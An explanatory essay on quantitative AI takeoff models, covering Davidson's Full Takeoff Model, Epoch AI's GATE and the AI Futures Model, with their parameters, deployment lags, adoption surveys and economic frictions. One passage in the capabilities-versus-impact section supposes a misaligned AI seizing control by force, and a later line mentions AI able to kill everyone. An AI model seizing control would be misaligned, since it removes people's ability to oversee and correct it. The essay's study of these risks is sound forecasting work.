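# What quantitative models of AI takeoff leave out, and which way the omissions push

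## What takeoff models calculate and what they assume

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing some of the mental work that people do to doing all of it, and then to doing it much better than they can. A quantitative takeoff model is a set of equations that a computer uses to simulate, year by year, what AI can do during that period. The modeller supplies estimates of inputs such as how fast spending on AI grows and how much harder research becomes as the easy ideas run out. The length of the period matters because, as Tom Davidson argues in his full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), a fast takeoff leaves people less time to react to warning signs and to do safety work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. It also leaves less time for the technology to spread beyond whoever develops it first.

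Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model for that report, which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published in 2023. He measures takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a fault. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" is stricter than "perform" because it also requires enough computing power to run a copy for everyone the AI replaces. Davidson admits that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary, but one lucky success such as driverless vehicles might account for 5%, and at 50% the world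 would already look very different. AI at the 20% mark could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output, a fifth of what the world's workers earn.

Timelines are the years in which AI reaches given levels, and takeoff speed is how long it takes to get from one level to another. Timelines can shorten while takeoff lengthens. Suppose automating the first 20% of tasks turns out to be easier, but full automation stays as hard as before. Partial automation then starts sooner, which gives the AI of that stage longer to help with research, so full automation also arrives earlier than it otherwise would. Takeoff still takes longer, because the start of partial automation moves forward by more than full automation does.

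### The loop

The main models share a feedback loop. Companies buy computing power, and researchers improve the algorithms so that each unit of computing power achieves more. Computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, which determines the share of tasks that AI can do. AI then does part of the research, so the next improvements come faster. In models that include an economy, AI also raises output, which frees more money for chips.

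Effective compute is the least familiar of these quantities. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains it through a comparison: if the original algorithms would need ten times the training compute to match a system trained with better ones, the better ones have a "compute efficiency gain" of ten, and effective compute is that gain multiplied by the compute actually used. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Davidson breaks the quantity into three parts:

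effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Because the parts multiply, their growth rates add. That makes a rough estimate possible without any simulation:

takeoff time ≈ distance ÷ average speed

The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess in 2023 was four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, though he considered anything from one to eight plausible. He acknowledged that his evidence was thin. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times the compute of GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough, for a total of about five orders of magnitude. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggested about two.

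To estimate takeoff speed, Davidson first ignored any help from AI. Effective compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers could still divert a rising share of the world's chips to their largest training run, and by about 0.4 once that share stopped rising. At an average of 0.5, covering a distance of four orders of magnitude takes eight years. His simulation, which treated investment and its bottlenecks more carefully, gave about 12 years without AI's help and about five when AI could contribute to research and the economy. Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from his ranges, and the median takeoff lasted about three years. The median was lower partly because the random draws tended to give a shorter distance, and partly because some of them made AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

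The step from 12 years to five depends on how much partial automation helps. Davidson uses a production function, a formula that turns inputs such as labour and machines into output. If AI takes over a fraction *x* of the tasks in research, the people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*). There may also be far more AI workers than there were human ones. How much the surplus helps depends on the substitution parameter, written ρ, which sets how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, the gain is at most

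1/(1 − *x*)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's guess of ρ = −0.5 makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of tasks then multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, automating 50% by between 2 and 8, and automating 75% by between 4 and 64. Most of the acceleration comes late, when humans do only a small share of the work.

Davidson fitted past data and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produced about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. He also applies a parallelisation penalty, because twice as many researchers working side by side make less than twice the progress.

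All of these figures date from 2023, and at least one, the rate of software progress, looks slow today. Davidson made the deliberately cautious assumption that software efficiency doubles every two and a half years. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which presents another of the models, cites studies in which the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. Davidson estimates that a faster rate would bring full automation two to five years closer and also shorten takeoff. The sequence of eight, five and three years is best read as a demonstration of the method.

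Whatever numbers he puts into the model, Davidson assumes that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train fully capable AI with the ideas of 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. He also assumes that ability rises continuously as inputs grow, though he gave about a 6% chance to a substantial jump somewhere around the human range. The method reduces everything about an AI system's ability to one number. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, who maintain the AI Futures Model, also use this approach, but they wrote in August 2026 that the idea of a single quantity of training compute that determines ability is looking harder to defend.

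### Three models

The Full Takeoff Model simulates the world economy, including AI research. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* that accompanies the interactive version, its core is three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes capital, labour, effective compute and a level of automation as inputs. The user sets the compute needed for full automation (Davidson's median was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms), the gap in compute between 20% and 100% automation, the returns to research and the strength of various bottlenecks. The user also sets when investors recognise AI's potential and start increasing spending faster, which by default happens once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. The model then calculates yearly paths for software, hardware, training runs and world output, which determine the dates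 of the milestones. Davidson's report put the median date of full automation at 2043, while the online description gives 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years.

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and leans further towards economics. The first of its three modules turns investment into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the third turns automation into output, consumption and new investment. A single imaginary decision-maker, the "social planner" of economic theory, chooses how much to invest and how to split compute between training AI and running it, to maximise the present value of everyone's consumption. The automated share of tasks stays at its present level until effective compute reaches *T*/10^Δ, then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute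 until it reaches 100% at *T*. Here *T* is the effective compute needed for full automation, and Δ is the number of orders of magnitude over which the share rises. Running a trained system for longer can partly replace a larger training run. If each factor of 100 in running compute can replace a factor of 10 in training compute, a training run of 10^30 FLOP can do the work of one of 10^31. Users can vary these numbers to see the effect on growth, investment and the pace of automation.

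The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and revised several times during 2026, is narrower and more detailed. It models a leading developer's software research, but not the world economy, and projects how AI's ability to do that research changes over time and when AI reaches a series of milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the first, Automated Coder, as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the next, Superhuman AI Researcher, as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers working without it. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence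 comes later, when AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

The inputs are projections of computing power and research staff, and estimates of AI's coding ability and research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. Research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which the company completes experiments, which depends on coding labour and on experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. Whether progress then accelerates depends on *m*, the number of times AI's taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and β, which measures how quickly further software gains get harder. With hardware and the rate of experiments held fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency *S* is proportional to *S*^(*m* − β). If *m* is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster,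 from better taste alone. If *m* is smaller, progress slows unless something else, such as new hardware, keeps it up.

The modellers also need to estimate when Automated Coder will arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they first did this by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In August 2026 they added two other methods, one based on companies' revenue and one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. For the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, 20 at Automated Coder, and a doubling of "uplift minus one" every five months. "Uplift minus one" therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and points to spring 2028.

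Lifland and colleagues revised that estimate in November, less than three months later, after considering an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They interpreted this as implying that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup that early. All the forecasters now considered 2027 the likely year for Superhuman AI Researcher, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

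### Uncertain numbers and missing terms

A model can be wrong because an input has the wrong value or because its equations leave out something that matters. The first kind of error is easy to explore by changing the input. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) singles out one parameter in the original AI Futures Model, which governs whether each doubling in task length is easier for AI than the last. Moving that parameter within its uncertain range could shift the predicted date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Davidson varied the compute needed for full automation, which he ranks as the most important parameter for takeoff speed. Lowering its median by five orders of magnitude moved the median date of full automation from 2043 to about 2034 and shortened the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7.

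When a model leaves out a mechanism entirely, users can't correct for it by changing a setting. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model had no term for the time a developer needs to retrain its main model with newly discovered algorithms, so each discovery made AI more capable immediately. Users could make research slower or ideas scarcer, but they could not delay a discovery's effect until the next training run. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that takeoff became somewhat slower after the modellers added an explicit simulation of the leading developer's training run. It adds that there might be similar things they had not thought of yet.

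Davidson's simulations gave a takeoff of 0.8 years at the 10th percentile and 12.5 at the 90th. All 10,000 runs used the same equations with different numbers, so the range reflects his uncertainty about the inputs but not about what he had left out. The range is wide, but it would cover the effect of a missing factor only by luck.

The two kinds of error are harder to separate in practice than in definition. A modeller can sometimes lower one number to stand in for a missing mechanism. *GATE*, for example, treats research as something money buys and does not track human researchers separately. It suggests that users who believe people are the bottleneck reduce the returns to research spending. This adjustment gets the average roughly right but the timing wrong, because a shortage of people would ease as AI took over their work, while the lower return would stay fixed. It is also not always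 clear afterwards which kind of error occurred. When the AI Futures Model missed the acceleration of autumn 2026, its developers considered both different parameter values and changes to the equations, but reached no strong conclusions.

### Delays that the models already contain

Some common complaints that takeoff models ignore physical constraints are out of date or were never true. Davidson's model includes a delay between hardware research and the resulting chips, because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade or build factories first. It also distinguishes the world's stock of chips from a year's production. It assumes that machines and equipment do a fixed share of tasks, which AI cannot take over. Davidson estimates, in what he calls a wild guess, that unlimited AI workers with no additional capital would raise world output only about sixfold. In software research, compute for experiments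 has the same role as machines, so a shortage of it can limit what even a very large AI workforce achieves.

GATE also models several constraints on computing. Hardware loses about 30% of its value each year, efficiency gains shrink as hardware and software approach assumed physical limits, and heat caps the total usable compute. Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs disproportionately more than expanding it slowly. GATE justifies this steep cost partly by the 1.6 to 2.2 years it takes to build a chip factory and start production. The model therefore treats the delay as an added cost, so its planner can get chips sooner by paying more, which real buyers often can't do while a factory is still being built.

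### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

Everything so far concerns what AI could do. Davidson calls this the capabilities takeoff and separates it from the impact takeoff, the time it takes AI to go from having a significant effect on the world to transforming it. His model counts automation as 100% once AI could replace all human mental labour, even if it has not replaced any workers. Economic measures track the impact takeoff. One measure Davidson uses is the time between world growth of 5% a year and 20% a year. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year. The Full Takeoff Model also estimates growth, but it assumes no lag between developing AI and deploying it, and Davidson warns that this makes its growth figures too high.

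The capabilities takeoff can be faster or slower than the impact takeoff. If regulation and safety concerns hold back very capable AI and then ease over decades, a fast capabilities takeoff produces a slow impact takeoff. If organisations adopt strong AI much more quickly than they adopted weak AI, the impact takeoff is faster. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes the extreme case, in which rules prevent almost all of AI's economic effects until a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with people's, seizes control by force.

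A single omission can therefore push in different directions depending on whether one measures capabilities or impact. Suppose, using invented dates, that AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2035. If employers adopt it immediately, both takeoffs last five years. Now suppose employers need five years to adopt the weaker AI and one year to adopt the stronger. Researchers and investors get less out of the weaker AI in the meantime, so full capability slips from 2035 to 2037, and the capabilities takeoff lasts seven years. The impact takeoff runs from 2035 to 2038, which leaves people only three years between the first large effects and the last. Full automation comes later by both measures.

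Overall, Davidson expected impact to mostly lag behind capability, though he thought much of it might arrive quite suddenly once AI was superhuman. He thought the time from AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output to AI that could kill everyone if it wanted to would be many years shorter than his model implied. He also thought it could plausibly be negative, meaning the dangerous AI would exist before AI added that much to output.

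## Delays between building AI and using it

The Full Takeoff Model assumes that organisations deploy AI as soon as it can take over a task. A footnote in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* lists what would delay deployment in practice: regulations, incumbents who resist automation, and the difficulty of fitting a new system into the way people work. The equations include none of these, so users can't add them by changing an input.

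### How lags act on takeoff

In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson describes two effects of lags, which push in opposite directions. If organisations take years to start using early AI, it contributes later to research, chip production and the economic growth that pays for more chips, so full automation comes later. The 20% milestone hardly moves, because it depends on what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. The capabilities takeoff therefore gets longer.

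Davidson's model puts a rough limit on this slowdown. His simplest estimate leaves out AI's help, and he suggests thinking of it as a world where companies build the systems but only ever use them for demonstrations. In his full simulation, AI's help shortens takeoff from about 12 years to about five, so even an endless deployment lag would add only about seven years. This assumes investors would keep increasing their spending at the rate he supposes while nobody earns anything from AI, and they might well not.

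Lags may also shrink as AI improves, which would shorten the impact takeoff. A company might spend three years reorganising around a system that needs constant checking, but only three months adopting one that can take instructions like a new colleague.

Davidson's definitions already include part of the lag, because "readily" allows organisations at most a year to make the necessary changes. A system that could do a fifth of the world's mental work only after ten years of reorganisation therefore doesn't reach the 20% mark. Reaching it takes better AI, which is closer to AI that can do everything, and Davidson treats this as a reason to assume a shorter distance between the two. Adding that ten-year lag to the date of his 20% mark would count most of it twice. His definitions leave out the difference between the time organisations need and the time they take, which better AI might also reduce.

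Davidson adjusted his results by eye for these and other frictions, and expected takeoff to generally last about 30% longer than the simulations showed. The deployment lag accounts for only part of this adjustment, which also covers the time it takes to move workers to new tasks and the work of gathering data. The adjustment leaves out any unusually large effort to hold AI back for fear of catastrophe. It mainly affects the slow end of his range, raising the 80th percentile from 7.6 years to 10 and the 90th from 12.5 to 20. His median rises only from 2.9 years to 3 because he also raised the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year by about 10 percentage points, mostly to allow for a jump in AI's abilities.

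### A worked example

Suppose AI reaches one capability milestone in year 0 and a second in year 3, and that each has its effect on the world after some lag. The time between the two effects is

impact gap = capabilities gap + lag at the second milestone − lag at the first

If the lag stays at two years, both effects arrive two years later, in years 2 and 5, and the gap between them is still three years. If the lag falls from two years to six months, the effects arrive in years 2 and 3.5, and the gap halves to 1.5 years.

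Feedback from AI use to research delays the second milestone to year 4, because nobody used the first system for two years and it contributed less to research. The second milestone's effect comes in year 4.5. The capabilities gap has grown to four years, while the impact gap is 2.5 years.

| Case | Capabilities gap | Impact gap | First effect to second capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lag | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
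| Lag stays at 2 years | 3 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| Lag falls from 2 years to 6 months | 3 years | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| Lag falls, and weaker feedback delays the second milestone | 4 years | 2.5 years | 2 years |

In the last case, a model without lags would have predicted three years for both gaps, which is too short for capabilities and too long for impact. The impact gap is shorter than predicted whenever the second milestone slips by less than the lag shrinks. Here the milestone slips by one year and the lag shrinks by one and a half.

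The table's final column, which matters for safety, measures the time from the first visible effect of weaker AI to the existence of stronger AI, whether or not anyone has put the stronger AI to use. Only the first of these events has to wait for deployment, so a lag shortens the interval unless the lost feedback delays the stronger AI by as long as the lag itself. If the initial lag in the last case were five years and nothing else changed, the stronger AI would exist a year before the weaker AI had its first visible effect. Davidson similarly notes that people see the first clear signs of danger some time after AI becomes capable of producing them.

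The economic forecasts are also sensitive to lags. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time for world output in Davidson's simulations is 8.4 years. Two years before, it is 2.4 years, and one year before, it is 0.7 years. With a constant two-year lag between building AI and using it, and ignoring feedback, output would still be doubling every 2.4 years when AI became able to do everything.

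Lags may not shrink across the economy as a whole, even if they shrink for any given employer, because the tasks that AI takes over last may be in the sectors slowest to change. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* bases this argument on Baumol's "cost disease", in which less productive sectors take up a growing share of the economy. Much of American output already comes from inefficient sectors that the government runs or subsidises, and their share grows as AI gets better in other sectors. Suppose the lag is one year for the first tasks, in software and marketing, and six years for the last ones, in hospitals and schools. A three-year gap in capabilities between the first and last tasks then becomes an eight-year gap in impact.

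### Inside AI companies and chip factories

The lags that matter most for the capabilities takeoff are those in AI research and chip production, where AI helps make better AI. Davidson doesn't expect them to be large. Neither activity deals directly with the public, so there are fewer regulations and fewer customers who distrust AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* adds that AI companies are unusually good at using AI and face no particular barrier to adopting their latest models quickly.

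The companies also have a strong motive to use their AI in their own research. The AI Futures Project quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that perhaps the most significant thing about advanced AI is its use to speed up AI research. The project cites a *TIME* article about Anthropic as evidence that companies already use their own systems. It also cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who put AI's share of the company's code at 30% in 2025, and the project expects such figures to keep rising.

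But writing code is only part of research. If AI took over 30% of research tasks, the formula behind Davidson's model would imply at least 1.4 times the research output. Writing 30% of the code would speed up research less, because researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for computing power to run them. Figures like Microsoft's are good evidence that programmers adopt AI quickly, but weaker evidence about research as a whole.

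Chips are the harder case for Davidson. A better algorithm can go onto every existing chip immediately, but a better chip design has no effect until a factory has made the chips, and his own report calls the resulting lags "significant". The Full Takeoff Model already allows for these lags, so they are not an omission, but they show that a lack of regulators and wary customers removes only some of the reasons for delay. Davidson also thinks the lags might be long enough that fully capable AI arrives before earlier systems have improved hardware much. Most of the feedback during takeoff would then have to come from software.

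### How quickly everyone else adopts AI

Outside the AI companies, estimates of adoption vary widely depending on who or what researchers count. AI Frontiers' May 2026 commentary *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* cites US Census Bureau data from surveys of businesses that put AI use below 10% in most sectors.

Surveys of individuals give much higher numbers. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a Stack Overflow survey of programmers, 62% already used AI to help them code and another 14% planned to start soon. In another survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. One of the post's writers, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, thinks the figure for doctors is about right based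 on what he sees around him, but the Bay Area is not typical.

These results can be reconciled, because people can use AI at work even if their employer hasn't adopted it. A doctor who asks a chatbot whether a treatment plan is missing anything counts as a user, but a survey of businesses could record no adoption if her hospital has bought nothing and changed nothing. The surveys of individuals also give little information about how much people use AI. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides published by the World Bank, compares the finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI with an estimate that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The same research estimated the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That is exactly a quarter of the share of hours, so the calculation appears to assume that AI makes an hour of assisted work 25%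 more productive.

The data behind those estimates come from August 2024, and use has surely grown since. They still show how far adoption can trail the headline number. Davidson's 20% mark refers to tasks that AI could take over completely, whereas even the highest estimate here is that people use AI as an aid for 3.5% of their hours. RAND (2025) notes that productivity gains typically come some time after the breakthrough that makes them possible.

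Economists disagree about how much this friction will slow growth. According to AI Frontiers, Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth over a decade, while the models of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, barely reach 0.5. Both organisations accept that AI does useful work, but they differ on how much of that work the economy can absorb. Over ten years the difference compounds to about 10% of output. That is a lot of money but tiny compared with the growth that takeoff models predict, though neither forecast is about AI that can do everything.

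### When regulators decide

Regulation, liability and insurance rules can delay the use of AI even when the technology works. Health care, for example, makes up roughly a tenth of output in rich countries. AI already reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, according to AI Frontiers, but a hospital that wants to use it must deal with medical device rules, malpractice liability, insurers' payment codes and state credentialing boards. American law has not settled who is liable when an algorithm misses a tumour. In Europe, the AI Act classes medical AI as high-risk, which adds further requirements.

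The lag varies too much between uses for a single number to describe it well. A doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without anyone's approval, while a hospital that wants to rely on equally capable software has to satisfy all of these bodies. Better AI also helps with only some of the steps. An algorithm that missed fewer tumours might ease worries about liability, but the hospital would still need insurers to pay for its use.

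Rules for particular products do almost nothing to slow AI research, though. Software that reads scans, for example, isn't used to design chips or run experiments on language models. These rules mainly delay AI's impact, and they affect capabilities only if developers lose revenue or experience they needed. Laws meant to slow frontier development would affect capabilities directly.

### Will it take decades?

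Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for long lags in a 2025 essay, and restated it that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to take decades to unfold, as the effects of earlier general-purpose technologies did. According to AI Frontiers, this took 40 years for electrification and 20 for computerisation.

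They divide the path from research to impact into four stages, each with its own limits on speed. Researchers develop new methods, but tend to crowd around popular ideas. Companies turn the methods into products, which have to be reliable as well as capable. People start using the products, but need time to learn how to use them and what is safe. Finally, organisations, laws and norms adapt. Narayanan's example of this last stage is the electrification of factories, which required changes to organisations and business models. The newsletter's other example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

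The original essay also drew on Narayanan and Kapoor's review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to anticipate how a complicated model will behave outside tests. They cite a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

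In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks, and doesn't think the expected growth is due to anything radiologists can still do better than AI. Davidson's model adds up tasks, so if Narayanan is right, AI could reach 100% by its measure while employers still had reasons to keep people.

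Delays in adopting AI lengthen the impact takeoff only if different employers adopt the same system at different times. If every effect of AI arrived exactly 20 years late, the impact takeoff would start 20 years later but be as short as the capabilities takeoff. Suppose instead that AI that could do every cognitive task appeared overnight, and employers adopted it at a steady rate over 20 years. It would be doing 20% of the work after four years and all of it after 20, so the impact takeoff would last 16 years even though the capabilities takeoff was instantaneous.

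Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter that they predict slow impacts "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so their thesis is compatible with a short capabilities takeoff. In 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, but their argument about impact doesn't depend on that view.

If progress in AI requires widespread use, slow adoption would hold back the next generation of AI as well as the effects of this one. Narayanan and Kapoor think research and use feed each other, as they did over the two decades it took to develop self-driving cars. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which superintelligence emerges from a laboratory in relative isolation.

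The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how quickly AI has large effects. Doctors started using chatbots without waiting for their hospitals, because chatbots didn't need a medical director, a contract worth millions or staff training, as a sepsis tool had. In the project's scenario, the users that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and slow adoption by hospitals does little to delay them. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies, which the scenario had placed in late 2026. The project admits that it doesn't know much about how armed forces use AI, and signing contracts is only an early step towards changing a military. It also accepts that industry has more barriers, because firms may need robots and refitted factories.

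*AI is not normal technology* objects to the reasoning from history. Impacts may well be gradual at first, but that doesn't mean AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. The worked example above supports this objection. When the lag falls from two years to six months, nothing visible happens for two years, and then both effects arrive within eighteen months. We would expect low adoption in the early years whether lags are about to shrink or will last for decades, so seeing it does little to settle the dispute.

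The disagreement is about whether better AI can shorten these delays. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help companies get past bureaucracies. AI Frontiers suggests, more modestly, that AI might automate compliance work and speed up regulatory approvals. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that many of the limits on AI lie outside the technology, and that no improvement to its design will remove them. They also think AI companies are starting to agree. OpenAI, for instance, now sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere.

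One of their own examples suggests that the answer varies from case to case. For nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, hardly any ChatGPT users chose them. Then GPT-5 began switching to them automatically, and use rose dramatically. That lag came from people's habits, and a change to the product removed most of it, but such a change won't remove a lag caused by a malpractice rule. AI Frontiers proposes watching whether adoption accelerates or levels off in regulated, labour-intensive sectors such as health care. In May 2026 it judged that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics, but the low adoption figures it relied on can't show whether the lags are getting shorter.

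## Adding economic frictions to GATE

GATE lets users add some of the missing frictions and see how much the results change. According to Epoch AI's documentation, investors by default know the whole future path of automation, including that AI will eventually be able to do every task. Workers whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the tasks that remain. A single planner invests on everyone's behalf, so whoever pays for AI research also counts the benefits that go to competitors and the rest of the economy. Epoch AI built an optional addition to relax each of these assumptions.

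The Full Takeoff Model is less suited to this kind of test because it does not derive investors' spending from the profits they could expect, which Davidson considered a significant weakness. In GATE, a change in expected returns changes spending, which sets the pace of automation.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that without the added frictions, GATE's planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output. The aim is to automate work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year. World output then grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, but AI must be able to do 50% to 70% of tasks for growth to exceed 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth. Potlogea and Ho, who helped develop GATE, think the 2027 figure is extremely unlikely to be right, and the frictions came from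 a search for changes that might make the model's results less extreme.

### Workers who can't change tasks

GATE combines the labour on all tasks into one quantity of effective labour:

*T* = (∫ *T*ᵢ^ρ d*i*)^(1/ρ)

Here *T*ᵢ is the amount of human and AI labour on task *i*, and ρ is the substitution parameter, with a default of −0.65. Because ρ is negative, the tasks with the least labour limit total output. Workers who move from automated tasks to the remaining ones ease that bottleneck.

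The labour addition assumes the opposite extreme, in which each worker can do only one task and leaves the workforce for good when AI takes it over. The number of people available for each task then grows only with the population:

*L*ᵢ(*t*) = *L*ᵢ(0) × e^(*gt*)

Suppose AI labour on the automated tasks is unlimited. If AI takes over a fraction *x* of tasks and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, effective labour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *x*)^(1 − 1/ρ), the same formula that gave the ceiling for Davidson's research tasks. If nobody moves, the exponent falls to −1/ρ. With GATE's default ρ, automating 40% of tasks multiplies effective labour by 3.7 if workers move and by 2.2 if they don't. At 90% automation the factors are about 345 and 35. At 100%, whether workers can move no longer matters, because no task needs a person.

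*GATE* nevertheless describes the effect of labour reallocation on the path of growth as typically modest. This may be partly because AI labour is never unlimited in the simulation. A planner who faces tighter bottlenecks also has more reason to automate the tasks that cause them.

Real labour markets lie between the two extremes, because people retrain, search for jobs and move house. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models this middle case for the United States. Displaced office and professional workers look for jobs in other occupations, where their search is less effective, and employers are slow to cut wages. In the most extreme of the paper's three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, yet the economy grows by 15% a year. This suggests that very fast growth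 is compatible with high unemployment, but the scenario can't show whether unemployment would slow AI down, because the pace of AI is an input to the model.

Davidson's model also assumes that displaced workers move to new work instantly, so nobody is unemployed until AI can do everything. He thought this made sense for a tool such as Copilot, which speeds up part of a programmer's job, but not for AI that replaces a whole occupation, such as truck driving. He expected AI to replace whole occupations in the general economy but not in AI research, where people would shift to the parts of their jobs that AI couldn't yet do. Since the capabilities takeoff depends mostly on AI research, he didn't think modelling slow reallocation would make the takeoff much longer.

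That argument is weaker for the later stages of takeoff. By the Automated Coder milestone, AI can do roughly all of a software engineer's job, which is the case Davidson did not expect. If the engineers couldn't switch to designing experiments, the research company would lose their contribution. With Davidson's ρ of −0.5 and half of research tasks automated, research output could then rise at most fourfold instead of eightfold. But many people who write code at AI companies also plan experiments and interpret results, so the loss is probably smaller.

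### Investors who doubt full automation

The uncertainty addition gives the planner several possible automation curves, which share a path at first but flatten at different maximum shares of tasks. The planner chooses investments **x** to maximise expected welfare:

Σ *G*(*f*ᵢ) × *U*(**x**, *f*ᵢ)

*G*(*f*ᵢ) is the probability that the planner assigns to curve *f*ᵢ, and *U* is the welfare if that curve is the true one. Uncertainty about the curve reduces investment because the planner gives weight to futures in which much of the money achieves little, and because the planner dislikes risk.

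When automation passes the maximum of one of the curves, the planner discards that curve. In Epoch AI's example, investors start with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at four fifths, and a 20% chance that it reaches all of them. Once AI can do more than half of tasks, the documentation splits the discarded 50% equally between the other two possibilities, which gives 55% and 45%. The formula in *GATE* scales up the remaining probabilities in proportion, which would give 60% and 40%. By either method, investors become certain of full automation once AI can do more than four fifths of tasks.

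The true curve is always the most optimistic one on the list, so doubt can delay automation but always turns out to be wrong. Users can rule out full automation by capping every curve at, say, 80%. Epoch AI reports that the dynamics up to the cap are generally similar, provided the cap is high enough.

### Research that benefits competitors

When a company discovers a better algorithm, its competitors and customers get much of the benefit, so the company has less reason to pay for the research than society does. Economists call such benefits positive externalities. In GATE, the growth rate of hardware efficiency is

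*g* = θ × *H*^(−φ) × *I*^λ

where *I* is research spending, *H* is the efficiency already achieved, and λ sets how much extra spending speeds up progress. Software follows the same rule. The addition introduces an "R&D wedge", ξ, which makes the planner underestimate what research will achieve. *GATE* writes the perceived effect of an extra dollar as

∂*g*/∂*I* = θ × λ × *H*^(−φ) × (*I*/ξ)^(λ − 1)

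There seems to be a mistake here. With the default λ of 0.14, the exponent is negative, so a larger wedge would make an extra dollar look more productive, the reverse of what the text describes. Presumably the planner should act as if each research dollar were 1/ξ dollars. On that reading, even a wedge of 10 lowers the perceived effect of research spending by only 28%, because 10^(−0.14) is about 0.72.

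According to the paper's appendix, the planner commits to an investment plan based on the wrong returns, and the simulation then runs that plan with the true ones. The documentation instead says the addition also lowers the true returns, and calls it "quite conservative" for that reason.

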